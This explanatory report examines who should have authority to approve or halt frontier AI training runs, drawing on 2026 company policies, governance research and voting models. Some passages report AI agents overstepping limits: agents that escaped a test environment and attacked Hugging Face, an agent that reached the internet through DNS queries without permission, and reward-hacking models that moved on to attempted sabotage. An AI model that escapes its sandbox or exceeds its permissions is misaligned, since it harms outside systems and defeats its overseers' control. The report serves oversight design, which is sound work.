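# Who should hold the power to halt a frontier AI training run

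## What does it mean to halt a training run?

A training run is the continuous computation in which an AI model learns, either from data or from feedback on its own attempts. The most capable models come from runs that last weeks or months. The companies that carry out these runs, called frontier developers, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind and Meta. Halting a run means stopping the computation, either temporarily or permanently. Engineers routinely do this for technical reasons, but there is much less agreement about who may order a halt when the developer wants to continue. Answering that question requires first specifying what the order would stop, because a model goes through several stages between raw data and public release.

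### From raw data to a model in use

Developers first collect text, images and other material, largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. Next, they pre-train the model, a network whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by over 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which encodes broad knowledge but is not yet a product.

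Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, which *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) breaks into a loop of steps. The model attempts a task, such as answering a question, writing a program or taking a series of actions in a software environment. A scoring system rates the attempt using human preferences, another model or an automatic check such as running the program. The algorithm then updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model produces the next batch of attempts. This stage matters for halts because the model now acts, unlike in pre-training. It may run code and use tools, and it may be able to reach the outside world if its environment is badly sealed.

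The developer periodically saves a copy of the model and tests it. Zhang and colleagues describe three possible outcomes: continue training, revise the set-up, or accept the version. The developer commonly uses an accepted model internally before releasing it to customers or the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about this internal use.

### Why a run can stop and start again

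The saved copy, called a checkpoint, holds the weights, the optimiser's state (the training algorithm's running record of its recent adjustments) and whatever else the run needs to resume. To restart, engineers set up the job again across the machines, load the checkpoint on every machine and continue training from that point.

They developed this routine because the hardware keeps failing. Each chip in a large run waits for the others' results before its next step, so one dead machine can idle thousands of healthy ones. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a paper on tracing such faults, cites a cluster of roughly 10,000 chips with 100 to 230 critical failures a week. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run was interrupted about every three hours, according to figures in *GoCkpt* (2025). People also stop runs on purpose, and *MoFa* (2025) lists changing a run's settings and reallocating machines among the ordinary causes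 of interruption. A halt for safety reasons would therefore need no new technique, at least where the developer cooperates.

A halt also wouldn't destroy much work. Checkpoints are too large to save at every step, as *FFTrainer* (2025) explains, so a sudden stop loses whatever the run has computed since the last save. With frequent saves, that can be only minutes of work. Google saved snapshots of its PaLM model every ten minutes. Delay is the larger problem, because an expensive cluster stands idle while competitors keep going.

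Choosing which checkpoint to go back to is harder. Wang describes chips that return wrong numbers without reporting any error. Those numbers corrupt the weights, and the newest checkpoint may already be affected. Bad behaviour could persist in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had learned to cheat their scoring system went on to wider misconduct, including attempted sabotage. If a developer halts a run for that reason and resumes from the latest checkpoint, the model will still have the habit. A checkpoint is also a working model, so staff can run it and thieves can copy it while training is halted.

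### Five acts that pass for one another

News reports and policy proposals use "pause", "halt" and "shutdown" loosely. At least five different acts go by these names.

| Act | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a start | A run that has not begun | Other runs; all existing models |
| Pausing a run | Computation already under way | Tests and use of the saved checkpoint |
| Refusing the next stage | The move from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or from a small run to a larger one | Study of the model as it stands |
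| Blocking a release | Access for customers or the public | Training and internal use |
| Shutting down a running system | A model at work, inside or outside the company | Training that does not depend on that system |

OpenAI did most of these in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while smaller runs and tests continued. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued throughout. OpenAI handled the release of Astra,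 the model then in development, separately. It restarted the large run on 28 August and had still not released the model when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) four days later.

On 18 August OpenAI wrote of a "planned" run that remained "on hold", but on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had "previously paused". If both posts refer to the same run, as they seem to, it is unclear even from the company's own posts whether the run had begun before it was put on hold. This matters for the design of rules, because someone who can only approve new runs could have prevented a run that had not begun, but would have had no say over one already under way.

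Halting training can also be confused with halting inference, which means running a model to get outputs from it rather than adjusting its weights. In September OpenAI paused training again after another escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes a staff member who described the pause as a stop to all inference for the most capable models. In reinforcement learning, stopping inference has much the same effect as stopping training, since the model learns from attempts that it generates by inference. Pre-training needs no such attempts and could continue under an order to stop inference. An order to stop training, on the other hand, might leave agents running all over the company. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on training, on post-training and on inference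 as separate capacities that a government may need.

### Hazards that arise before release

Blocking a release guards well against harm that customers do with a product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a second kind of harm, in which a model with strong hacking skills may take unauthorised actions without any malicious user. OpenAI acknowledges that this risk applies to internal development as much as to public use.

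OpenAI identified Astra's cyber capabilities before any customer had used the model. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capability in Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The September escape also took place during a test, so a ban on releasing the model would not have prevented it. An agent working on an information-search task had no permission to use the internet, but it found that it could send queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

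Ordinary internal use carries risks that tests do not catch. OpenAI withdrew one unreleased model from internal use when problems emerged and later restored limited access. According to IT Brief UK, the company conceded that deployment brings out behaviour that earlier evaluations miss. A model's weights could also be stolen, and Barnett and colleagues argue that once hostile actors have a powerful model's weights, it is very hard to stop them from using it.

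A release gate can therefore come too late, but so can a halt to training. Barnett and colleagues point out that if a dangerous model already exists, the authorities have to control its use, and limits on further training matter less. Deciding earlier means relying on weaker evidence. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and before a run begins there is no model to test, so anyone who refuses to let it start is acting on a forecast.

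### Approval power, stop power and six questions

Two kinds of authority cover the five acts. Approval power is the authority to decide whether a run or other hazardous work may begin or move to its next stage. Its holder can refuse a start, refuse the next stage or block a release. Stop power is the authority to order such work to stop once it is under way, whether or not those doing it agree. Pausing a run and shutting down a running system both require stop power. The two powers differ most when their holders do nothing, because work normally waits until it is approved but continues unless it is ordered to stop.

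The power to halt a training run is different from the right to inspect it or to warn about it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. It counts overseers as having control only if they can intervene "while intervention can still alter the outcome". By October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no frontier developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

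Rosenbacke and colleagues also list rules that an outside supervisor with a stop power would need. Their list and the distinctions above lead to six questions for any design, which can be applied to a small rule that OpenAI adopted in August. Automated monitors watch the company's more capable models when they use tools in reinforcement learning and evaluations. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively, within 30 minutes, that the alarm is false.

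1. Who holds the power? Here it is three teams of the company's own employees. Other designs would give it to a board, a regulator or an outside inspector.
2. What triggers it? A trigger is the finding or event that permits or requires a halt. OpenAI's is a suspected security breach. It could also be a test score, or a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a rule applies.
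3. What evidence does a halt need? OpenAI's rule favours caution, since doubt is enough to stop the work and only proof of a false alarm keeps it going. Most people subject to an outside regulator would want the burden the other way round. Rosenbacke and colleagues see no escape from the trade-off: a low bar interrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through.
4. What happens if nobody acts? OpenAI describes a pause that staff must carry out, with no automatic stop behind it, so an unanswered page would presumably leave the run going. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have a supervisor record its decisions not to act, and have someone review them.
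5. How long does the halt last? The August rule sets no limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend.
6. Who makes the restart decision, and on what evidence? In September OpenAI set its own condition. It would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had carried out further red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. It was also the judge of whether it had met that condition. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company's announcement came on 23 October, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) records, some three weeks after the decision that an outsider might have wanted to question.

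### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until 2026, calls to slow AI development came mostly from critics outside AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change through a few months of disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Claude was by then writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and the company warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July.

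A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories, fewer than the count in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want these means available in case a slowdown becomes necessary, but they do not call for a halt now or say who would have the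 authority to order one.

OpenAI paused twice within three months, which is some evidence against the claim that nobody can slow down alone. But both pauses were short, OpenAI chose their scope and when they ended, and it had just suffered a serious security failure. They provide little evidence about whether a developer would accept a halt of several months that it thought unnecessary while its rivals kept training.

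Pacing is also a broader idea than halting. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability come into existence. A government could attempt this by rationing computing power, without stopping any particular run. The authors' simplest option, however, is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. They regard it as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume, and they believe the US government could impose it almost at once. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training while the public kept every product it already has.

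## Why give approval and stopping to different bodies?

If approving a training run turns out to have been a mistake, the body that approved it would have to admit that in order to stop the run. If that body also exists to promote the industry, it would have to hurt the companies it is supposed to help. A separate body would start without either problem and might notice things the approver had missed. Giving both powers to one body would be the simplest arrangement, since its staff would already know the run and nobody would have to wait for a second opinion. Most of the relevant research comes from psychology and economics and is not about AI.

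### Backing out of one's own decision

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to carry on with a course of action, or put more into it, after evidence that it is failing. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, people who had chosen an investment themselves put more money into it after bad results than people who had inherited the choice. The usual explanation, self-justification, is that bad news threatens people's belief in their own competence, and one more investment might still prove them right. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) repeated Staw's work with methods registered in advance and found partial support for it.

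*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, a 1997 set of experiments, found that senior executives also had a strong bias towards persisting with failing product launches. Better information did little to reduce the bias, and neither did asking executives to commit, at launch, to stopping rules they had devised themselves. An AI developer does something similar when it publishes its own conditions for a pause. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the standard advice for avoiding this bias in a working organisation, because it rested mainly on studies of students. Their paper, *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the later ones.

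A new decision maker may not always be necessary. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, raise this question for projects that work as real options, where an early investment buys the right, but not the duty, to continue later. Their results run against the usual expectation. A training run that needs fresh approval at each stage resembles such a project. An approver who has agreed only to the first stage has less to reverse, so staged approvals by a single body might achieve some of what separate bodies would.

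Most of this evidence concerns managers spending their own firm's money. A regulator that approves a run risks its reputation instead, and the experiments don't measure how hard that is to give up. A separate body with the power to stop runs would also have its own past decisions to defend. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one, and study how such mistakes affect later choices. After ordering a halt, the stopping body may be slow to accept that the run was safe, and if the halt proves needless, it may hesitate to order another.

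### The price of an honest inspector

Principal-agent theory covers cases where a principal relies on an agent who knows more and wants something different. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe frontier AI as a chain of such relationships, in which the public relies on governments, governments on developers, and boards on executives. At each link, the people deciding may know more than those who depend on them and have stronger reasons to proceed than to pause. An overseer adds another link, because it is also an agent and the industry may win it over.

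*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) examines when two overseers resist capture better than one. Its main example is Canadian aviation, where one department had both regulated the industry and investigated its accidents. In the paper's model, a firm can take costly precautions or skip them and make an accident more likely, and the government can't see which it has done. The government rewards the firm when no accident happens, but withholds the reward if an inspector reports carelessness. One inspection may take place before any accident and another after it. A careless firm therefore has reason to bribe the early inspector to keep quiet, perhaps with the promise of a job, and the government must pay inspectors enough to make honest reporting the better choice for them.

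The result assumes that larger bribes lose a greater share of their value on the way to the recipient, for instance because large payments are easier to notice. If one body carries out both inspections, the firm can spread its bribe evenly across all possible outcomes. If a different body investigates after an accident, it may uncover the deal. A bribe is then worthless in that outcome, so the firm has to offer more in the others, where the larger bribe loses a greater share of its value.

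Let S be what the firm expects to gain from the early inspector's silence, a the probability that no later investigation succeeds, and k(x) the value to the inspector of a bribe of x. A combined body needs a reward of k(S) to stay honest, while a separate early inspector needs a × k(S/a), which is smaller whenever k rises more slowly as bribes grow. For example, if S = 4, a = 0.8 and k(x) = x − x²/20, the combined body needs a reward of 3.2 and the separate inspector needs 3.0.

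The saving is small and conditional. Hiriart and colleagues find that one body does as well as two if inspectors are honest anyway, or if bribes of every size lose the same share of their value. They assume that the two bodies never collude with each other and, at first, that each expects the other to stay honest. When they relax the second assumption, the later inspector must also be paid, and separation is better only if early inspections are likely enough to find the truth. Separation also tends to increase the number of investigations, and so the budget. They acknowledge a rival result from Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in which corruption grows because several officials with power over the same firm each demand their own bribe. Hiriart and colleagues respond that a government can design pay and institutions to prevent this.

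The later inspector in this model arrives after an accident, whereas the holder of a stop power is supposed to act before one. In both cases, though, the earlier official knows that somebody else will read the same records. An approver who passes a weak application has more to fear if an independent body will examine the run a month later.

### How often two checks make the same mistake

Even honest and impartial officials make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of proposed runs are dangerous, and that an approver misses 30% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of safe runs. Suppose also that a second body with the same error rates checks every run the approver lets through and can stop it.

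| Arrangement | Dangerous runs that go through, as a share of all runs | Safe runs wrongly blocked, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | 1.5% | 4.75% |
| Approver plus an independent check | 0.45% | About 9.3% |
| Approver plus a check that misses 80% of what the approver missed | 1.2% | About 9.3% |

In 1,000 proposed runs, the independent check catches between 10 and 11 additional dangerous runs and wrongly blocks about 45 additional safe ones. It is worth having if a dangerous run does more than about four times as much damage as a wrongful block. If both bodies tend to miss the same dangerous runs, the second check catches only three more, and the ratio has to exceed 15. If their false alarms also overlapped, the second check would wrongly block fewer additional safe runs. Someone who fears a catastrophe will easily accept either ratio, while someone thinking of a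 contained security lapse may accept neither. The share of runs that are dangerous matters just as much. If it is one in 200 instead of one in 20, even the independent check needs a ratio of about 45.

So the benefit depends heavily on whether the two bodies make mistakes on the same cases, which they can do even if they are separate. If both rely on the developer's own test results, a flaw in those tests will mislead both. Reviewing the run later probably helps more than separation, because the reviewer can examine a checkpoint instead of relying on a forecast. But the approver could do that review itself. The arithmetic supports a second review, but it supports a second body only if the approver's staff would bring their old assumptions to the new evidence. The research on escalation gives some reason to think they would.

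### What a second body costs

A separate body usually starts out knowing less than the approver, which has read the application and questioned the engineers. An outsider must depend on the developer for access and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede, for the expertise to interpret what it sees. If this makes the second check miss 60% of the dangerous runs that reach it, dangerous runs still fall from 1.5% to 0.9% of the total. A poorly informed check can therefore be useful if its mistakes are independent of the approver's. The approver could also share its file with the second body. Inside knowledge does not guarantee that people will recognise a problem, either. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

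A more serious problem is that each body may rely on the other, which can make two bodies worse than one. An approver who knows that somebody else can stop the run may read less carefully, and the other body may assume that an approved run is safe. If each then misses 60% of dangerous runs, 1.8% of all runs are dangerous and go through, compared with 1.5% under one careful approver. Two bodies do worse than that approver whenever each misses more than about 55% of dangerous runs. Hiriart and colleagues find that early and late inspections can reinforce each other, but in their model the government sets how often each takes place, so the finding doesn't address staff who become less careful. A better safeguard is to test each body separately on cases where the answer is known.

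Splitting the powers can also let both bodies avoid blame. After a disaster, the approver can say that the other body never intervened, and that body can say that the run had approval. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, though they warn that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend. A split can make responsibility clearer if the approver answers for whether the evidence justified starting the run and the stopper answers for how it responded to later evidence.

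Involving several bodies delays a halt only if they must agree before a run stops. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) note in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that the time a group spends sharing information depends on how its members talk. If each of five bodies needs an hour to present its evidence, they take five hours when all of them listen at once and 20 when they confer in pairs. Either could be too long during a security breach. A body that can order a halt alone acts as quickly as a single regulator would. The extra waiting then falls on approvals and restarts, where it costs money but does not leave a dangerous run going.

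### One holder acting alone, or several in agreement

Letting any one of several bodies stop a run alone makes stopping faster but produces more false alarms. Suppose five bodies hold this power and judge independently, each with the error rates assumed above.

| Holders who must agree to stop | Chance that they stop a safe run | Chance that a dangerous run continues |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 23% | 0.2% |
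| Two | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Three | 0.1% | 16% |
| Four | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| All five | Almost zero | 83% |

Requiring a second holder to agree prevents nine-tenths of wrongful stops and still catches nearly 97% of dangerous runs. Requiring all five to agree would make the power almost useless. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best rule depends on how good the projects are on average and on which mistake the judges tend to make. With these figures, and if 5% of runs are dangerous, requiring two holders is best when letting a dangerous run continue does between about three and 136 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. Above 136, any one holder should be able to act. That ratio is hard to reach if a halt lasts several months, but much easier if it lasts a few days, because a shorter wrongful stop does less harm.

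The unilateralist's curse is the general form of this problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each launch an initiative and who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the initiative's true value V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, at least one of N people goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V)^N. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the initiative is worth −1, one person acting alone would launch it 16% of the time, while at least one of four people would launch it about half the time. The most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead, even though nobody in the model is systematically biased.

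Bostrom and colleagues call the case where anyone can block an initiative "formally equivalent" to the case where anyone can start one, with the sign reversed, so the most pessimistic person decides. By their formula, a single holder of the power to stop a run would stop one worth +1 about 16% of the time, and at least one of five holders would do so 58% of the time. Among developers, the unilateralist's curse makes dangerous runs more likely, because any one developer can begin a run that the rest have declined. Letting any holder stop a run might offset some of that bias, but the two biases may not cancel. The curse is also milder for actions that people can undo, such as halting a run with a saved checkpoint, but Bostrom and colleagues warn of a wasteful tug-of-war between people who disagree.

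"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes that people who want to act alone consider why others do not. A holder who wants to stop a run when four colleagues do not should treat their disagreement as evidence and require a stronger signal. In the paper's worked case, where the value itself is also uncertain, the best threshold for acting rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. This works only if the colleagues have assessed the run themselves. If they are all relying on one another, their silence is not evidence, and a cautious holder will wrongly decide against a justified halt. Majority voting avoids the calculation and comes close to the best possible result in the paper's simulations. A rule that the tallest person decides does nearly as well, which suggests that there is little to gain from giving many bodies independent power to stop a run when one competent body could hold it.

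*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, objects that lone dissenters have often been right. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. The essay also argues that many pressures already discourage people from acting alone. An official who wants to halt a billion-dollar run would feel many of these pressures, and requiring colleagues' consent would add another. A commenter on the essay objects instead that the argument assumes everyone acts for the common good. Someone with ties to a rival developer might stop runs to give that rival an advantage, and someone with ties to the developer itself might never stop any.

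Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed for a change. If five bodies must all agree to a halt, each can veto the halt, but if any one of them can order it, each can veto continuing the run. Hirsch and Shotts (2023) analyse how vetoes work when good proposals take effort to develop. With moderate veto players, groups on both sides compete to develop proposals. As the veto players become more extreme, one side gives up, and eventually nobody develops proposals and gridlock follows. By the same logic, a body with the power to halt runs gives developers little reason to prepare better safety evidence if it would object to almost any run, and gives inspectors little reason to build a case for a halt if it would never agree to one.

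*Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) proposes a way to keep the veto without letting every doubt block a decision. Under unanimity, a slightly worried member can only object by casting the same blocking vote as one who is certain of harm. Under the proposed rule, each member can vote yes, no or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. In the paper's model, this rule does at least as well as both majority rule and unanimity, and always better than one of them. For a training run, stop holders could register doubts that force a halt once a majority shares them, and veto only when they are sure. But in the model, members whose private interests favour the status quo always veto, whatever the evidence. The rule is designed to protect these members, and it would also protect a stop holder that opposed every run.

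## Can a company's own board, safety committee or staff stop a run?

Inside a frontier developer, the chief executive usually has the clearest authority to stop a training run. The board can overrule or replace the chief executive. Safety committees mostly advise, though some can forbid a release. Engineers can shut off a run, but they seldom have written authority to keep it off if their managers object. Most developers have published conditions under which they would stop, but the pauses of 2026 came after security failures.

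### What the companies promise in writing

Developers set out these conditions in safety frameworks, voluntary documents on how they will handle the most severe risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report every three to six months and decide whether the company's development and deployment plans are acceptable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body described below, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already create much of the danger.

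This approval is for a report, not a training run, so a run of two or three months could begin and end between reports. If Anthropic finds that a model already in internal use poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

Anthropic makes two commitments to delay development of what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or would dramatically accelerate AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own precautions are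 worse. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation that most worries people who want a halt. In other cases, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can without a policy.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if careful developers pause alone, the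 least careful ones set the pace. That is a serious argument against unilateral halts, but the company's promise to stop now depends on what its rivals do.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a firmer trigger. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its partial pause over Astra in August 2026 met this requirement only if OpenAI had specified those safeguards by then, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had.

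The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the 2025 editions of the other companies' frameworks. "Not stated" means that the framework gives no clear answer on that point.

| Company | Who decides on a pause | What triggers a pause in development | Who can override the decision | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two scenarios that depend on rivals; otherwise discretion | Not stated, except where the board and Trust must approve a Risk Report | Board, after consulting the Trust |
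| OpenAI (April 2025) | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | "Critical" capability without specified safeguards | Board | Company leadership, advised by the same group |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal councils that approve a response plan | A warning threshold in tests, with a pause optional | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | A risk that the company cannot sufficiently reduce | Not stated | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes |
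| Meta (February 2025) | Senior leaders | A model that would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not stated | None for training; xAI may shut down a running system | Not stated | Not stated |

Where a framework names nobody who can override the decision, a board can still instruct its executives under ordinary company law. But the board would have to find out about the problem first, and no framework in the table requires a board to approve each large run before it starts.

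The triggers are also easy to revise. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its board must approve every change but only has to consult the Trust, so the trustees could object to a weaker trigger but not block it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test for such documents. A company should name the person who can stop the work, give the date from which the arrangement applies, publish a number that outsiders can check, and show that someone has used or tested the stop. They would accept an honest statement that nobody has yet stopped anything. Anthropic's policy gives job titles and dates, but no record of a practice halt. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, forbids the models from resisting shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the models, but point out that it doesn't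 specify who has the power to shut them down.

### What the Trust and the Foundation can compel

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its main legal power, as Anthropic described it in 2023, is to elect and remove a number of directors that grows over time to a majority of the board. Under Anthropic's policy, the trustees also receive regular briefings, can require an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the choice of reviewers.

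None of these lets the trustees order a halt. They could refuse to approve a Risk Report where their approval counts, or replace directors until the board gives the order. Both routes are slow compared with a training run. An outside review alone allows 30 days for comments. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the for-profit company's directors since the restructuring of October 2025, and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety at the company. The restructuring needed the acceptance of Delaware's attorney general, who secured terms that let the committee require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release even if the company's own rules would allow it.

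That is stronger than anything the Trust has, because the committee can forbid something directly. But the terms mention release and not training. A lawyer might argue that "measures" could include pausing a run, and an executive could reply that the drafters would have mentioned training if they had meant to cover it. The board's general power to reverse management's decisions is a safer basis for stopping a run. But when the new structure took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Although the Foundation is a separate legal body, largely the same people would have to take opposite positions in their two roles for it to disagree with the company's board.

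### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

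1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

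None of the four layers includes a power to halt a run. The board committee comes closest, since stopping a run might be the only way to fix some problems, but no layer specifies a finding that would require a stop or who could restart the run. The outside auditor can report that the controls have failed but has no further role.

The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies are accepting responsibility. The signatories left room for later laws. For now, a board would be better informed under the accord but no more willing to act.

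### November 2023: a board uses its strongest power

The best-known use of a board's authority over a frontier developer was at OpenAI in 2023. A non-profit board then controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave little further explanation.

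Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the old board left.

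OpenAI's board was not trying to halt a training run when it dismissed the chief executive. A law firm later reviewed the events, and OpenAI's summary of its findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore doesn't show that boards can't stop runs. A month's pause in one run would be much easier for employees to accept than the loss of their chief executive, and a board that explained its reasons might well have kept more of them on its side.

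The episode does show that a board's legal power may have little effect if the staff can leave together. The directors had enough votes, but Microsoft could still use its money and computing power to rebuild the team elsewhere. A halt of several months would threaten the value of the same shares and could provoke a similar revolt. The board was also poorly informed. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board that isn't told about a product launch is unlikely to learn of a worrying result halfway through a run.

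### The 2026 incident: who knew and who could act

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the difficulty lay further down the organisation. According to Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, 700 of about 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The activity was mainly a test of hacking skills, not a training run, but staff faced much the same decisions.

- May: OpenAI engineers could have raised the unauthorised traffic they saw, but they did not grasp its significance until July.
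- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test.
- 7 to 13 July: Many of the key events leading to the breach took place. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from.
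- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI got in touch to ask about its effects, still unaware that its own agents were responsible.
- 19 July: OpenAI identified an attack on one of its internal systems, linked it to the agents' tests and began cancelling stolen credentials.
- 20 July: OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so. As Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts, only then did OpenAI realise that the two incidents were one.

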